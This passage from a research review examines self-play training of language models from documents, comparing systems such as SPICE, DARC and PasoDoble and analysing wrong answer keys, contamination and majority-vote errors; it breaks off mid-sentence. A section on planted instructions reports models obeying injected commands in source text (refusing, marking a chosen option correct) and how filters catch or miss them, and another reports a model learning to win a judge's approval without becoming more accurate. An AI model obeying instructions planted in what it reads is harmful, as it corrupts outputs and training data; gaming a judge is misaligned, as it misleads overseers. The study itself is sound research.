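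*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test on six models. In its system, PasoDoble, a proposer reads a short mathematical text of up to 1,024 tokens and writes a question with an answer. A separate solver tries the question six times without seeing the text. The proposer earns 1.1 − p, where p is the solver's pass rate, plus a small bonus for novelty. It earns nothing if the question is too similar to recent ones or if the pass rate is 0.2 or lower, which often means the answer key is wrong.

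Before self-play, each role trains on about 2,000 examples from a larger model to learn the required format. The table shows the solver's average score on six mathematics tests after this training, and then after self-play either without or with documents.

| Model | Before self-play | Without documents | With documents | Effect of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.01 | 12.75 | 12.10 | −0.65 |
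| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.14 | 23.78 | 22.61 | −1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.24 | 26.50 | 26.75 | +0.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.63 | 37.04 | 38.27 | +1.23 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.19 | 30.88 | 33.81 | +2.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.54 | 46.18 | 51.23 | +5.05 |

Documents slightly lowered the scores of the two smallest models, but helped more as model size increased in both families. On the 4B model, documents roughly doubled the gain from self-play, from 4.6 points to 9.7, and raised the score on all six tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smallest models don't understand much of the text, so they write wrong answer keys for questions about it, while without a text they write only questions they can solve.

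Another condition in the same experiment kept the documents but froze the proposer. The 4B model then scored 46.84, barely more than the 46.18 it scored with a trained proposer and no documents. It scored 51.23 with both. The low score with a frozen proposer fits the disappointing results of SPICE's fixed 32B proposer and suggests that a proposer has to learn how to turn documents into useful questions. The published conditions don't include a frozen proposer without documents, which would show whether the benefits of documents and proposer training add up or depend on each other.

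PasoDoble provides the best evidence so far that documents cause part of the improvement, but only in mathematics. It didn't clearly improve scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. *SPADE* (2026) describes PasoDoble as improving beyond R-Zero's plateau, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run R-Zero under the same conditions. PasoDoble also levels off. On one mathematics test, the 1.7B model's score rose from 45% to about 63% in the first 120 steps and then fluctuated between 61% and 67%.

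### Practice, reading or format?

A model might also improve just from training on the text of the corpus. Fan and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the next token in DARC's documents, without any questions or rewards. The SPICE run in their table used the same corpus.

| Training | 4B mathematics | 4B general | 8B mathematics | 8B general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 27.9 | 63.3 | 33.1 |
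| Next-token prediction | 62.9 | 31.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| R-Zero | 61.1 | 32.2 | 67.6 | 36.3 |
| SPICE | 63.6 | 33.5 | 67.9 | 36.5 |
| DARC | 66.7 | 34.1 | 71.1 | 37.8 |

On the 4B model, next-token prediction added 9.8 points in mathematics, nearly as much as SPICE's 10.5 and more than R-Zero's 8.0. It also added 3.4 points in general reasoning, compared with 5.6 for SPICE. On the 8B model, it achieved about half of SPICE's gain in mathematics and about 70% of its gain in general reasoning. DARC's self-play outperformed next-token prediction on both models, by 2.3 to 5.6 points.

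R-Zero gained almost as much without any documents, so the documents can't be credited with the 4B model's whole gain of nearly ten points in mathematics. Part of the gain that all these methods share probably comes from better answer formatting. The untrained 4B model scored 72.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in this setup, and 87.8 in R-Zero's paper. That gap accounts for about three points on the average of five mathematics tests, and almost any training that gets the model to present its answers properly could close it. Zhang and colleagues also found that untrained models score much lower when the prompt contains no worked examples.

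Zhang and colleagues also tested random rewards on the 1.7B model. They replaced the check against the answer key with a coin flip, but still gave zero to any response without a properly marked answer. The reward then carried no information about which answers were right. The model scored 32.2, compared with 38.3 for the full system, but this was still 7.6 points above its score before self-play, more than half of the full gain. (With completely random rewards, including for badly formatted answers, the score collapsed to 0.8.) Zhang and colleagues treat the experiment as proof that the proposer's answers matter, and the answers clearly do. But it also means that the gain over the model's score before self-play greatly overstates what the solver learned from correct answers.

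POP's results fit this account. Further pretraining on the source text lowered the scores of a model that already followed instructions and so had little left to learn about format. The difference between a grounded system and an ungrounded one is a much more useful measure of how much the documents help than either system's gain over its starting point.

Documents may also help by supplying exercises that people wrote. A third of the texts that PasoDoble's proposer read contained an explicit mathematical problem, often from homework or a textbook. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to trace where the proposer's questions came from. For most of training, it classed 40% to 49% of them as copied directly from the text. Usually, more than half of the answers could be derived from the text alone. In this case, grounded self-play partly collects existing exercises and selects those of the right difficulty.

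### A few thousand labeled examples instead

If ready-made exercises explain much of the benefit, a small set of good ones might replace the corpus. R-Few, by Yu and colleagues, adds such a set to R-Zero, taken from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. The smaller version of R-Few uses 1% of them, or about 2,300. The proposer's prompt for each new question includes zero to five of these examples. The solver trains on both the examples and the proposer's questions, limited to those it answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time, with extra weight on the examples.

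In the table by Fan and colleagues, this version of R-Few is about level with SPICE on Qwen3-4B (49.9 against 50.2) and ahead of it on Qwen3-8B (55.1 against 53.9). Yu and colleagues instead use the scores from SPICE's own paper, 51.4 and 55.4 on the same nine tests, which put SPICE ahead on both models. A version of R-Few that uses a larger share of the examples, 5%, scored 50.7 and 56.7. The ranking depends on which SPICE scores one trusts, but on these benchmarks a few thousand labeled questions seem to help about as much as 20,000 raw documents.

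Training the proposer matters here too. When Yu and colleagues used the larger set of examples but didn't train the proposer, the 8B model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0, close to R-Zero's 67.6.

On the smaller model, training on a large set of existing questions still works better than self-play from documents. General-Reasoner, which trains on the full WebInstruct collection without self-play, scored 54.3 on Qwen3-4B, ahead of both SPICE and DARC. On Qwen3-8B it scored 56.0, about level with DARC's 56.3. Self-play from documents is therefore most attractive in fields with plenty of text but few collections of questions. The standard benchmarks mostly test mathematics and science, where such collections are easy to find.

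### Could the test questions be in the corpus?

Grounded self-play is particularly vulnerable to benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. Problems from popular public benchmarks such as MATH and GSM8K circulate on the web with solutions. A proposer that copies nearly half its questions from web text could copy a test question and its answer, and the solver would then practice on that question repeatedly.

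Fan and colleagues argue that DARC does more than memorize its corpus, because it outperforms training by next-token prediction on the same documents. That comparison doesn't rule out contamination. If a document contains a test question, practicing that question with a reward for the right answer could easily help more than reading it once.

WIST provides the best evidence that contamination doesn't explain all of grounded self-play's advantage. Li and colleagues use lists of allowed and blocked web addresses, partly to keep benchmark questions out, and WIST still beat R-Zero on all four models. But these lists can't catch every copy of a question on an unlisted site. A stronger test would be to delete every document in the corpus that contains a benchmark question and repeat the training. Testing on problems written after the corpus was complete would also work.

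SPICE's result on AIME 2025 is a good candidate for such a check. With the 4B model, SPICE led R-Zero by 13.9 points, but the lead was only 3.8 points in the figures from Li and colleagues. Contamination could produce an unusually high score on one public test, but so could luck, because the test has only 30 problems.

Benchmark contamination can also affect ungrounded systems, because the base model may have seen the benchmarks during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues gave a 1.7B model the first 80% of each question that PasoDoble's proposer had written and had it complete the rest. It reproduced the exact ending of 7% to 15% of the questions written with documents and 22% to 37% of those written without. Some of the ungrounded questions may be memorized problems, but the higher rate doesn't prove it, because a model should also be better at predicting questions that came entirely from a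 copy of itself.

### Small models and two opposite trends

All of these comparisons use small models. Most use models with at most eight billion parameters, and the largest model Li and colleagues trained has 14 billion. This matters because the effect of documents seems to change with model size, and the evidence is mixed on whether it grows or shrinks.

SPICE's lead over R-Zero is smaller on the larger model in every available pair. It falls from 5.4 points to 2.4 between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in SPICE's own paper, from 2.0 to 0.2 in Fan and colleagues' figures, and from 1.2 to 0.5 in Li and colleagues' figures. It also shrinks in both pairs of OctoThinker models. A larger model already retains more of what the documents contain, so reading them may give a proposer less of an advantage over working from memory. In PasoDoble, however, the benefit of documents grew steadily from half a billion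 parameters to four billion.

Both trends could be real. The smallest models may be too poor at reading comprehension to write good questions about a document, and large ones may have already learned most of what a general corpus contains. In that case, documents would help mid-sized models most, and larger models would need more specialized text.

WIST's medical results offer some support for this. Li and colleagues set medicine as the target subject and tested three sizes of Qwen3 on medical exam questions. The average score rose by 1.8 points for the 4B model, 14.8 for the 8B and 10.0 for the 14B. At every size, WIST beat both R-Zero and a version of SPICE with a corpus of medical papers. But the gains are measured against the models before WIST training, so they may include the same improvements in format as the gains in mathematics.

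## Do documents prevent invented facts and wrong answer keys?

Better benchmark scores don't show that a system's answer keys are right. PasoDoble's coin-flip rewards raised a model's score even though they carried no information about correct answers. Liu and colleagues argue that, besides raising scores, SPICE prevents hallucination (a language model inventing facts) by taking questions and answers from documents. They describe this as "ensuring factual accuracy throughout the self-play loop".

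With a document, the proposer doesn't have to remember a figure. But a task can be faulty in several ways, and a document prevents only some of them.

### Four faults in a task

SPICE's example passage about the solar system gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. It also describes a scale model in which a circle 2 cm wide represents the Earth. These invented questions show what could go wrong when a proposer reads it:

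| Fault | Example | What the passage can do |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | "Why is the Moon wider than Mercury?" (It isn't.) | Helps if the proposer keeps to what the passage states |
| No unique answer | "Which moon is more than 3,000 km wide?" (Six moons are.) | Very little, because it mentions only one of the right answers |
| Needs the unseen document | "How wide is the circle that represents the Earth?" | Nothing, because the fault comes from using a document |
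| Wrong key | "What is the Moon's diameter?", with the Sun's diameter as the key | Helps if it states the answer, but less if the proposer has to work the answer out |

SPICE's prompt bans phrases such as "according to the text", but a question can depend on a passage without mentioning it, as the question about the circle does.

Real questions can combine these faults. Fan and colleagues print a medium-difficulty question that DARC's proposer wrote from a passage about monitoring network traffic. It asks for the "primary reason" to balance the load among routers. The keyed answer is to make measurement more efficient across the whole network, which roughly paraphrases the passage. Another option is to reduce the load on routers with high-speed memory. An engineer who hadn't read the passage could reasonably choose that, since load balancing is usually meant to relieve busy machines. DARC's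 prompt requires a single, unambiguous answer, but here a reader needs the passage to tell which of two reasonable answers is better.

SPICE's reward gives the proposer no reason to avoid wrong keys. Suppose six of the solver's eight answers to a multiple-choice question are right and the other two pick the same wrong option. The pass rate p is 0.75 with the right key and 0.25 if the proposer marks that wrong option as the key. The reward depends on p(1 − p), so the proposer earns 0.82 in both cases. With the wrong key, training reinforces the solver's two wrong answers. If the solver never picks the option wrongly marked as the key, the harm is smaller, because all eight attempts score zero and the solver learns nothing from the question.

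### The eclipse question

The two questions that SPICE's proposer generated from the solar system passage show how an answer key can become less directly based on the text. The question from step 50 is about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states, so the key is copied from the text.

At step 480, the proposer invented an alien moon that is 3,475 km wide, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The solver has to find the distance to the star. The extract that Liu and colleagues print from the passage doesn't include the 374,000 km figure.

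Two objects look equally wide when the ratio of diameter to distance is the same for both, so

3,475 / 374,000 = 1,391,000 / d,

which gives d = 1,391,000 × 374,000 / 3,475, or about 149.7 million km. The key is 149.6 million km, the Earth's distance from the Sun as the passage gives it. The two differ by 0.07%, so the key is sound.

The proposer probably started with the distance in the passage, 149.6 million km, and worked backwards to the invented figure for the moon. Using 149.6 million km as the star's distance in the same equation puts the moon at about 373,731 km, which rounds to 374,000. Our own Moon's average distance, about 384,400 km, would have put the star at 153.9 million km.

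The multiple-choice format also helps keep the answer key correct. The other options are 74.8 million, 374 million and 1,391 million km, so 149.6 million would be the closest option for any moon between about 280,000 and 654,000 km away. In a free-form version with 149,600,000 as the key, a solver that correctly calculated 149,707,626 would get no reward because the numbers don't match.

The key is still a number from the passage, but whether it correctly answers the question now depends on the proposer's scenario, formula and arithmetic. SPICE encourages this change by prompting the proposer to avoid directly stated facts and consider "what if" scenarios, and by lowering the reward once the solver has mastered simple questions. As the questions get harder, the keys therefore depend more on the model's own work and less on extraction from the passage.

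Answer keys are also more likely to be wrong when the solution has more steps. If a proposer made a mistake in 2% of steps (a rate chosen for illustration), a one-step key would be wrong 2% of the time and a six-step key about 11% of the time. The document can supply the right starting figures for each step, but the proposer can still make mistakes in reasoning from them.

### Does reading the document lead to better answers?

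DARC takes its answer keys from a teacher that can see the document rather than from the proposer. This helps only if reading the document makes the teacher more accurate, which Fan and colleagues tested. They gave a model the same questions with and without the document and looked only at cases where the results differed. The table shows the percentage of these cases in which the version with the document did better, so 50 means the document made no difference overall.

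| Document length | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 52.9 | 54.5 |
| Medium | 54.8 | 60.0 |
| Long (over 5,000 tokens) | 39.2 | 48.7 |
| Average | 50.9 | 53.9 |

For the base model, short and medium documents helped a little and long ones clearly hurt. Fan and colleagues suggest that long documents contain too much irrelevant text, and that instruction training helps a model pick out the evidence. They see the results as support for their method, with document length as a constraint. That is generous for the base model, whose average of 50.9 is barely above chance. The base model's results are also more relevant than the instruction-trained model's, because DARC's teacher is the model being trained and the main experiments start from base models.

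It isn't clear how reliable these win rates are, because Fan and colleagues don't explain how they decided which answers were right. If they used another model's answers, its mistakes would affect the results too. In their list of limitations, they describe DARC's answer keys as "inevitably noisy".

The result may also matter for SPICE, because its passages can be up to 5,992 tokens, and some would count as long here. SPICE's proposer has an easier task than DARC's teacher, since it can choose a question that the passage answers clearly. But its prompt asks for questions that connect different parts of the passage, so reading the whole passage well matters more.

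### What goes wrong when a model questions a text

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin et al., 2026) examines in much more detail how models write questions and answers from documents. It studies self-study, a method in which a model writes questions about excerpts from a document and then answers them with the same excerpts in view. The resulting questions and answers are used to train another model or a compressed memory of the document. Like self-play on documents, self-study uses a model to turn text into training tasks, but it isn't self-play because no solver's pass rate shapes the questions.

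The basic failure is that a model writes a question the excerpt can't answer, even with the excerpt in view. Alimaskina and colleagues had Qwen3-32B look for text supporting each question. It found no reliable support for 13.3% of the questions that Qwen3-4B wrote about a single research paper, 10.2% of those about clinical records and 0.6% of those about a collection of research papers. When Qwen3-32B wrote the questions, the figures were 11.8%, 2.9% and 1.0%, so a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem.

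Formatting also influences what a model asks about. Adding a banner that called a paragraph the most important passage in the excerpt raised the share of questions about that paragraph from 25.2% to 36.3%. Leftover web page code has a stronger effect. Alimaskina and colleagues spread copies of a block of code containing invented names, identifiers and numbers through each document. Averaged across six models, 85.3% of the questions generated from the single paper were then about the block, compared with 52.6% for the clinical records and 61.8% for the collection of papers.

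This contamination was heavy. A self-play proposer might learn to avoid such questions if they were free-form, because a solver that can't see the document can't know an invented identifier. The pass rate would be zero, and the proposer would get almost no reward. But the solver can guess at multiple-choice questions, and SPICE gives its proposer a fairly high reward for questions on which the solver is likely to guess, so the reward wouldn't remove them.

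A simple remedy is to choose in advance which sentence each question must be about. Doing so reduced the share of questions about the inserted block to 52.9% for the single paper and about 17.5% for the other two collections. However, such questions may miss connections between distant parts of a text, which SPICE's prompt is meant to elicit.

### Planted instructions

Documents can also contain instructions for a model, left by accident or on purpose. Alimaskina and colleagues tested 17 kinds of short instruction, such as to refuse the request or to include a certain phrase, by inserting them in the middle of 512 excerpts from each collection. On average, 87.7% of the answers followed the inserted instruction.

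Larger models were sometimes more likely to obey instructions that contradicted the task. When the task was to summarize and an instruction forbade a summary, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, obeyed the instruction in 26% of cases, compared with 74% for the 4B model and 95% for the 32B. The small model seems to have been safer mainly because it was less able to carry out the competing instruction.

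Using keywords and fixed patterns to remove suspicious sentences before the model reads the text cut the average from 87.7% to 12.6% and kept essentially all the legitimate text. The average was 22.0% with a trained classifier and 66.3% with a language model asked to find the instructions. But fixed patterns catch only familiar wording, and someone who knew the patterns could avoid them.

In SPICE, an instruction planted in a document can reach the proposer, which writes the answer key, but it can't reach the solver directly because the solver never sees the document. An instruction to refuse would probably lead to a badly formatted task that the system rejects, but an instruction to mark option C as correct could change only the key and leave the format intact. In DARC, the teacher is also exposed to planted instructions, and all eight of its answers come from the same contaminated text,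 so they could agree on a wrong key.

### False and outdated documents

Copying answers faithfully from a document prevents wrong answer keys only when the document is right. Suppose a passage gives the Moon's diameter as 34,750 km because of a typing error. A careful proposer copies the figure into the answer key, and the key passes any check against the passage. A solver that always gives the right diameter gets no reward and learns nothing, while one that sometimes answers 34,750 km learns to do so more often. The experiments in *Self-Study Reconsidered* did not test this case, because they used planted code and instructions rather than planted false facts.

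Programs have the same limitation. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) points out that self-play with an executor guarantees that the answer key matches the program, but does not correct errors in the program. A document guarantees even less, because a model has to read it correctly to get the answer, whereas an executor computes the program's output directly.

Outdated documents can lead to wrong answer keys in self-play. A book from 2004 might list nine planets, because astronomers reclassified Pluto only in 2006. A person quoting the book can give its date, but SPICE's prompt forbids any reference to the source, so that questions can be answered without seeing the document. A proposer could therefore easily write "How many planets orbit the Sun?" with nine as the key. Adding "in 2004" would make the key correct, but the proposer would have to know that the answer had changed,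 and the passage might not include its date.

Open web pages increase the risk. WIST uses its lists of allowed and blocked sites, compares each page's title with the topic, strips out menus and advertisements, and removes near-duplicates. It also compares the names of new subject areas with Wikipedia titles to stop the model from inventing fields of study. These steps can remove irrelevant or unreliable pages, but none checks whether a page's statements are true.

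Li and colleagues found that the full set of filters raised average scores by 0.5 to 1.7 points compared with only extracting the text from each page. On their smallest model, a 3B version of OctoThinker, WIST scored 24.5 and SPICE 25.2. They attribute WIST's lower score to noise in the web pages, which they think smaller models tolerate less well. The scores don't measure how much of that noise was false information.

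### What the checks catch

Most grounded systems check tasks before training on them, but the checks cover different faults.

The format check used in SPICE and WIST is the weakest check, because a well-formatted question can still have any of the four faults. SPICE also prompts the proposer to test its own question and, for free-form questions, to look for other interpretations. But the proposer runs this test in the same response as the question, with the passage and intended answer in its context, so a mistake that led to a wrong key can easily recur in the test.

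DARC's judge can catch questions on unrelated subjects, and perhaps some false premises, but it doesn't check the answer key. DARC's other check is a minimum level of agreement among the teacher's answers, which is set very low. Even a high minimum wouldn't catch wrong answers if the teacher misread the text the same way each time.

Agreement filters can even lower the share of valid questions. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) tested this on R-Zero, which uses no documents, with GPT-5.6-Sol judging 200 questions from each round. In the fifth round, 39.5% of all the questions were valid, but only 27.6% of those that passed the filter were. A likely reason is that such filters reject questions with too much agreement as well as those with too little. The solver answers many sound questions almost unanimously, so the filter removes them as too easy, while a muddled question can pass because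 it splits the answers and so appears usefully difficult. DARC sets no upper limit on its teacher's agreement, so it should be less prone to this problem.

*Search Self-play* (2025) uses a stricter check that tests the answer key as well as the question. The system first rejects questions that are very short, contain their own answer or were written without a search. The solver must then answer from the pages the proposer found, mixed with unrelated pages from other tasks that make the evidence harder to find. If the proposer misread a page, the solver may reach a different answer, and the task then fails the check.

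This check still misses some faults. If the pages are wrong, the proposer and the solver can both read them correctly and agree on a false answer. The check also cannot detect a question that is unanswerable without the document, because the solver has the document during the test. This second fault matters less for a search agent, which can look for the missing page, than it would for SPICE's solver.

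*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes another search system, which uses a frozen copy of the original model as a verifier. The verifier checks whether the question is valid, whether the evidence supports the answer and whether the chain of facts makes sense. The system also discards any question that the verifier can answer without searching. Freezing the verifier prevents it from becoming more lenient during training, but it still misses errors that the original model would miss.

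### How many keys are wrong?

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues report having people or a stronger model audit their answer keys. We know of no outside audit of either system's keys. Fan and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write answer keys for R-Zero's questions. Comparing that model's answers to DARC's questions with DARC's own keys would have given at least a rough error rate.

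The closest substitute is an audit of SearchMaster's tasks by GLM-5, a stronger model. Tan and colleagues had the proposer write ten tasks for each of 1,000 documents in each of three setups. GLM-5 counted a task as invalid if it gave away the answer or the retrieved evidence didn't support it. It also checked whether answering required several documents. The table gives percentages of the 10,000 tasks in each setup.

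| Proposer | Needs several documents | A single lookup is enough | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 24.2 | 47.1 | 28.7 |
| Untrained, prompt that requires a chain of evidence | 45.6 | 38.6 | 15.8 |
| Trained, same chain prompt | 78.6 | 15.0 | 6.4 |

With documents alone, more than a quarter of the tasks were invalid. Making the proposer lay out its evidence before writing the question nearly halved that share, and training cut the remaining share by more than half. This shows that a proposer can learn to write valid tasks more often when its reward depends on a check of their content. SPICE's reward depends only on format and pass rate, so its proposer might not improve in the same way. GLM-5 judged only whether the evidence supported the answer, so tasks with false sources or several right answers could still have passed.

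People have checked document-based questions outside self-play. For *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark about the regions of France, two volunteers reviewed 1,092 generated questions and were allowed to look up the answers. They judged 88.8% correct, 7.2% incorrect and 3.9% uncertain. The most common problems included questions about France as a whole, or about another country, instead of the intended region.

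*DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a set of questions built around ambiguous names, had similar results. Annotators checked the answers against Wikipedia and the database Wikidata and found about 91% correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.53 on the ambiguous questions and 0.77 on the others. Even people with the sources in front of them find it harder to verify an answer when a name has several meanings.

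More thorough filtering can do much better. *QUEST* (2026) trains research agents on synthetic tasks, and reviewers checked 200 tasks from its final training set. Pass rates for the questions and their solutions ranged from 98% to 100%, and only one question failed. But some tasks took more than an hour to inspect, which makes human review impractical for the tens of thousands of questions in a self-play run.

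These figures suggest that an error rate of several percent is plausible for lightly filtered questions. They can't replace an audit of SPICE or DARC, because the models and documents differ and none of these projects rewarded a proposer for making questions difficult.

An audit would also have to check more than whether the passage supports the key. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about recent machine-learning papers and then checks each answer against the pages it cites. Whether the pages supported an answer was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. Withholding unsupported answers cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 90.2% to 53.7%, because the scoring counted a blank as wrong. A self-play system could avoid this loss by writing another question. But if support and correctness were as weakly related there, the check would discard many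 correct keys and leave the proportion of wrong ones about the same.

The most useful audit of SPICE would have experts check answer keys from early and late in training, using other sources if needed. If the keys become less reliable as the proposer moves from copying facts to inventing scenarios, the experts should find more errors in the late questions. With 200 questions from each stage and an error rate near 10%, each estimate would have a standard error of about two percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large increase.

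## Do errors still reinforce themselves when tasks are grounded?

A wrong answer key does the most damage when it comes from the model's own mistake, because training on it makes the mistake more common and the next key more likely to be wrong. Majority voting creates this loop directly, since the model's most common answer becomes the key. A document can break the loop, but only if the model reads the document correctly.

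### One question, three answer keys

Suppose the right answer to a question is 15. The solver's ten attempts give 12 five times, 15 three times, and two other numbers once each.

Under R-Zero's rule, 12 becomes the answer key. The pass rate is one half, so the proposer earns the top reward (before any repetition penalty) and the question passes the filter. If the solver gives the same ten answers during training, each 12 gets an advantage of +1 and every other answer, including the three correct ones, gets −1. Training therefore makes 12 more likely, and it will probably win the next vote on a similar question by a wider margin.

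Now suppose the proposer wrote the question from a document and correctly copied 15 as the key. The pass rate is 0.3. By the same formula, each answer of 15 gets an advantage of +1.53 and every other answer gets −0.65, so training favors the right answer even though most of the answers were wrong.

If the proposer misreads the document and records 12 as the answer, the solver's advantages are the same as under the vote, so training again reinforces the mistake. SPICE's reward formula would also slightly favor the misreading, giving 1 for the wrong answer key and 0.92 for the right one.

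Still, a misread document is less dangerous than a wrong vote, which always picks a mistake the solver already makes often. An answer based on a misreading matches one of the solver's common mistakes only by chance or because both roles share a misconception. If the solver never gives that answer, the misreading has no effect on its training. Shared misconceptions are possible in SPICE, however, because one model plays both roles.

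Taking more votes doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed systems that train on an existing set of unlabeled questions by voting on the answers. Take a question with two possible answers, where the solver's chance of being right is at least γ below one half. The chance that a vote among m attempts picks the wrong answer is then at least

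1 − e^(−2mγ²),

which approaches 1 as m grows. A solver that is right 40% of the time wins a nine-way vote about 27% of the time, but a 101-way vote only about 2% of the time. More votes make the result steadier, whether it is right or wrong.

Outside evidence can change which answer wins the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) turn each attempt's calculations into a short Python program and give extra votes to attempts that the program confirms. In the example above, if the three 15s were confirmed and each counted double, 15 would beat 12 by six votes to five. The method helped most on hard problems, where wrong majorities are more common. A small mathematics model scored 7.7 on AIME 2024 before training, 15.8 after training with plain voting, and 20.8 with verification added. On the easiest problems in MATH, verification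 added only 0.2 points over plain voting.

### How often is the vote wrong?

Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's pseudo-labels twice. They first sampled 200 questions from each of three iterations and treated the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. In a later check, they used 500 questions, with Google's Gemini as the reference, and included a version of R-Zero in which one model plays both roles. The table gives the percentage of correct pseudo-labels for the 4B model.

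| Iteration | Separate models, GPT-4o | Separate models, Gemini | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 32.6 |
| 4 | – | 42.2 | 33.8 |

Both checks of the standard system show a steep decline, but the exact error rate is uncertain because the checks differ by 8 to 14 points for the same iterations. The reference models also make mistakes, and some of the questions may have no right answer.

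The questions also got harder, so self-reinforcing errors may explain only part of that decline. The first iteration's solver answered 59% of that iteration's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third iteration's. Even if the solver had not changed, its votes would probably have become less accurate. The lower accuracy with one shared model is more suggestive of self-reinforcing errors, because a model that both sets and solves the problems has more opportunity to repeat its own mistakes.

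Voting may do even worse on unfamiliar tasks. *Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play for questions about videos. Programs generate simple videos, such as a shell game, and record what happens in them, so the right answers are known. Across 7,420 questions, a vote among the solver's eight attempts would have picked the wrong answer 52.5% of the time (56.8% for a 4B model and 48.2% for an 8B one).

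These wrong votes would not all do the same harm:

| The solver's eight attempts | Share of all questions | Training with the voted key | Training with the true key |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is right, but a wrong option wins | 26.3% | Reinforces a mistake | Reinforces the right answer |
| All eight pick the same wrong option | 14.8% | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |
| All are wrong, but they differ | 11.4% | Reinforces a mistake | Changes nothing |

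The last share is what remains of the 52.5%. Unanimous mistakes have no immediate effect here, but they would do much more harm in a system that treats strong agreement as a sign of quality. A correct answer key helps the solver directly in about half the cases where the vote is wrong. In the rest, it can only prevent harm. The study counted the labels that voting would have produced but did not train a model on them.

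### Why a model can improve with half its keys wrong

R-Zero's 4B model reached its best mathematics score in the third iteration, when fewer than half of its answer keys were right according to Gemini, whereas the 0.6B model began to decline when 70.6% were right. The 4B result suggests that a wrong key doesn't always teach the model a wrong answer.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. (Chengsong Huang is also the first author of *R-Zero*.) Training combines many questions into a single update of the model's weights. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own answer key accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch of 256 problems, the majority answer was wrong on 76. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update based on votes still made the right answer more likely on 82% of these, because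 the other problems pushed the model in a useful direction.

Random mistakes in the scores largely cancel out. Suppose each score of 1 or 0 flips with probability ε. An answer that should score r then has an expected score of

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes the constant ε and leaves the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If 30% of scores flip at random, the average update is 40% as large but still points in the right direction.

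Scoring errors that follow a common rule don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues compared flipping scores at random with flipping them by a rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect answers as right. They measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. With 20% of scores flipped, the cosine was about 1 for random flips and 0.29 for flips by the rule. With 31% flipped by the rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Errors from majority voting behaved like random ones at each of the three points in training they examined.

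This result is less reassuring about a whole run than about a single update. After 20 steps of training on votes, the share of MATH problems on which the most common of 64 answers was right rose from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% when training used true answers. The errors also accumulated slightly faster over several steps than random ones would. The experiment used an existing set of varied problems, whereas a self-play proposer might keep generating one kind of question on which the solver makes the same mistake.

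By this reasoning, isolated misreadings in a document-based system should do little harm, because the other questions in the batch outweigh them. Repeated misreadings of the same kind are a bigger concern. If the proposer regularly leaves out the date that makes a statement true, for example, many wrong answer keys will train the solver toward the same mistake.

### Mistakes that both roles share

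*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* describes the closest test of that case, although it uses programs instead of documents. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base to misread "at most n" as "fewer than n". They then ran self-play in which Python executed the proposer's own code to produce the answer keys. Every key they audited for the affected tasks contained the misreading. After training on such keys, the model followed the true meaning no more than 3% of the time.

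When a copy of the model without the planted mistake wrote the code instead, that share rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. A document can offer a similar chance of correction only if the proposer understands it, and a model that misreads "at most" would probably misread it in every document.

A correct key isn't always enough either. The system trained only on tasks that the solver got right between one and seven times out of eight. If a solver gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts is

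1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077.

The filter would therefore reject about twelve out of thirteen tasks that could correct the mistake. SPICE has the same limitation even without such a filter.

Over a long run, majority voting can also teach a model to give the same answer to every problem, because a model that does so wins every vote. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models by majority vote on existing mathematics problems. Scores often rose early and then fell sharply as the models converged on a single final answer. Answer keys taken from documents remove this shortcut because the right answer varies from question to question. Multiple-choice questions could bring it back if the right option usually had the same letter, which is a reason to shuffle the options, as Tempo-Zero does.

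Errors can still reinforce themselves when an AI judge replaces the vote. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 4B model trained against a judge that had no reference answers. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the judge's approval rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Using judges from other model families didn't fix this. After one round, judges from three families all accepted 255 answers that they hadn't all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted at the start. A reference answer from a document would at least give the judge something to check the model's answers against.

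### What happens when the filter comes off

Much of the work on unstable self-play tries to improve the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that the admission filter, which they call a data gate, matters more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles on tasks like Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, in which the solver predicts a program's output. They varied three things:

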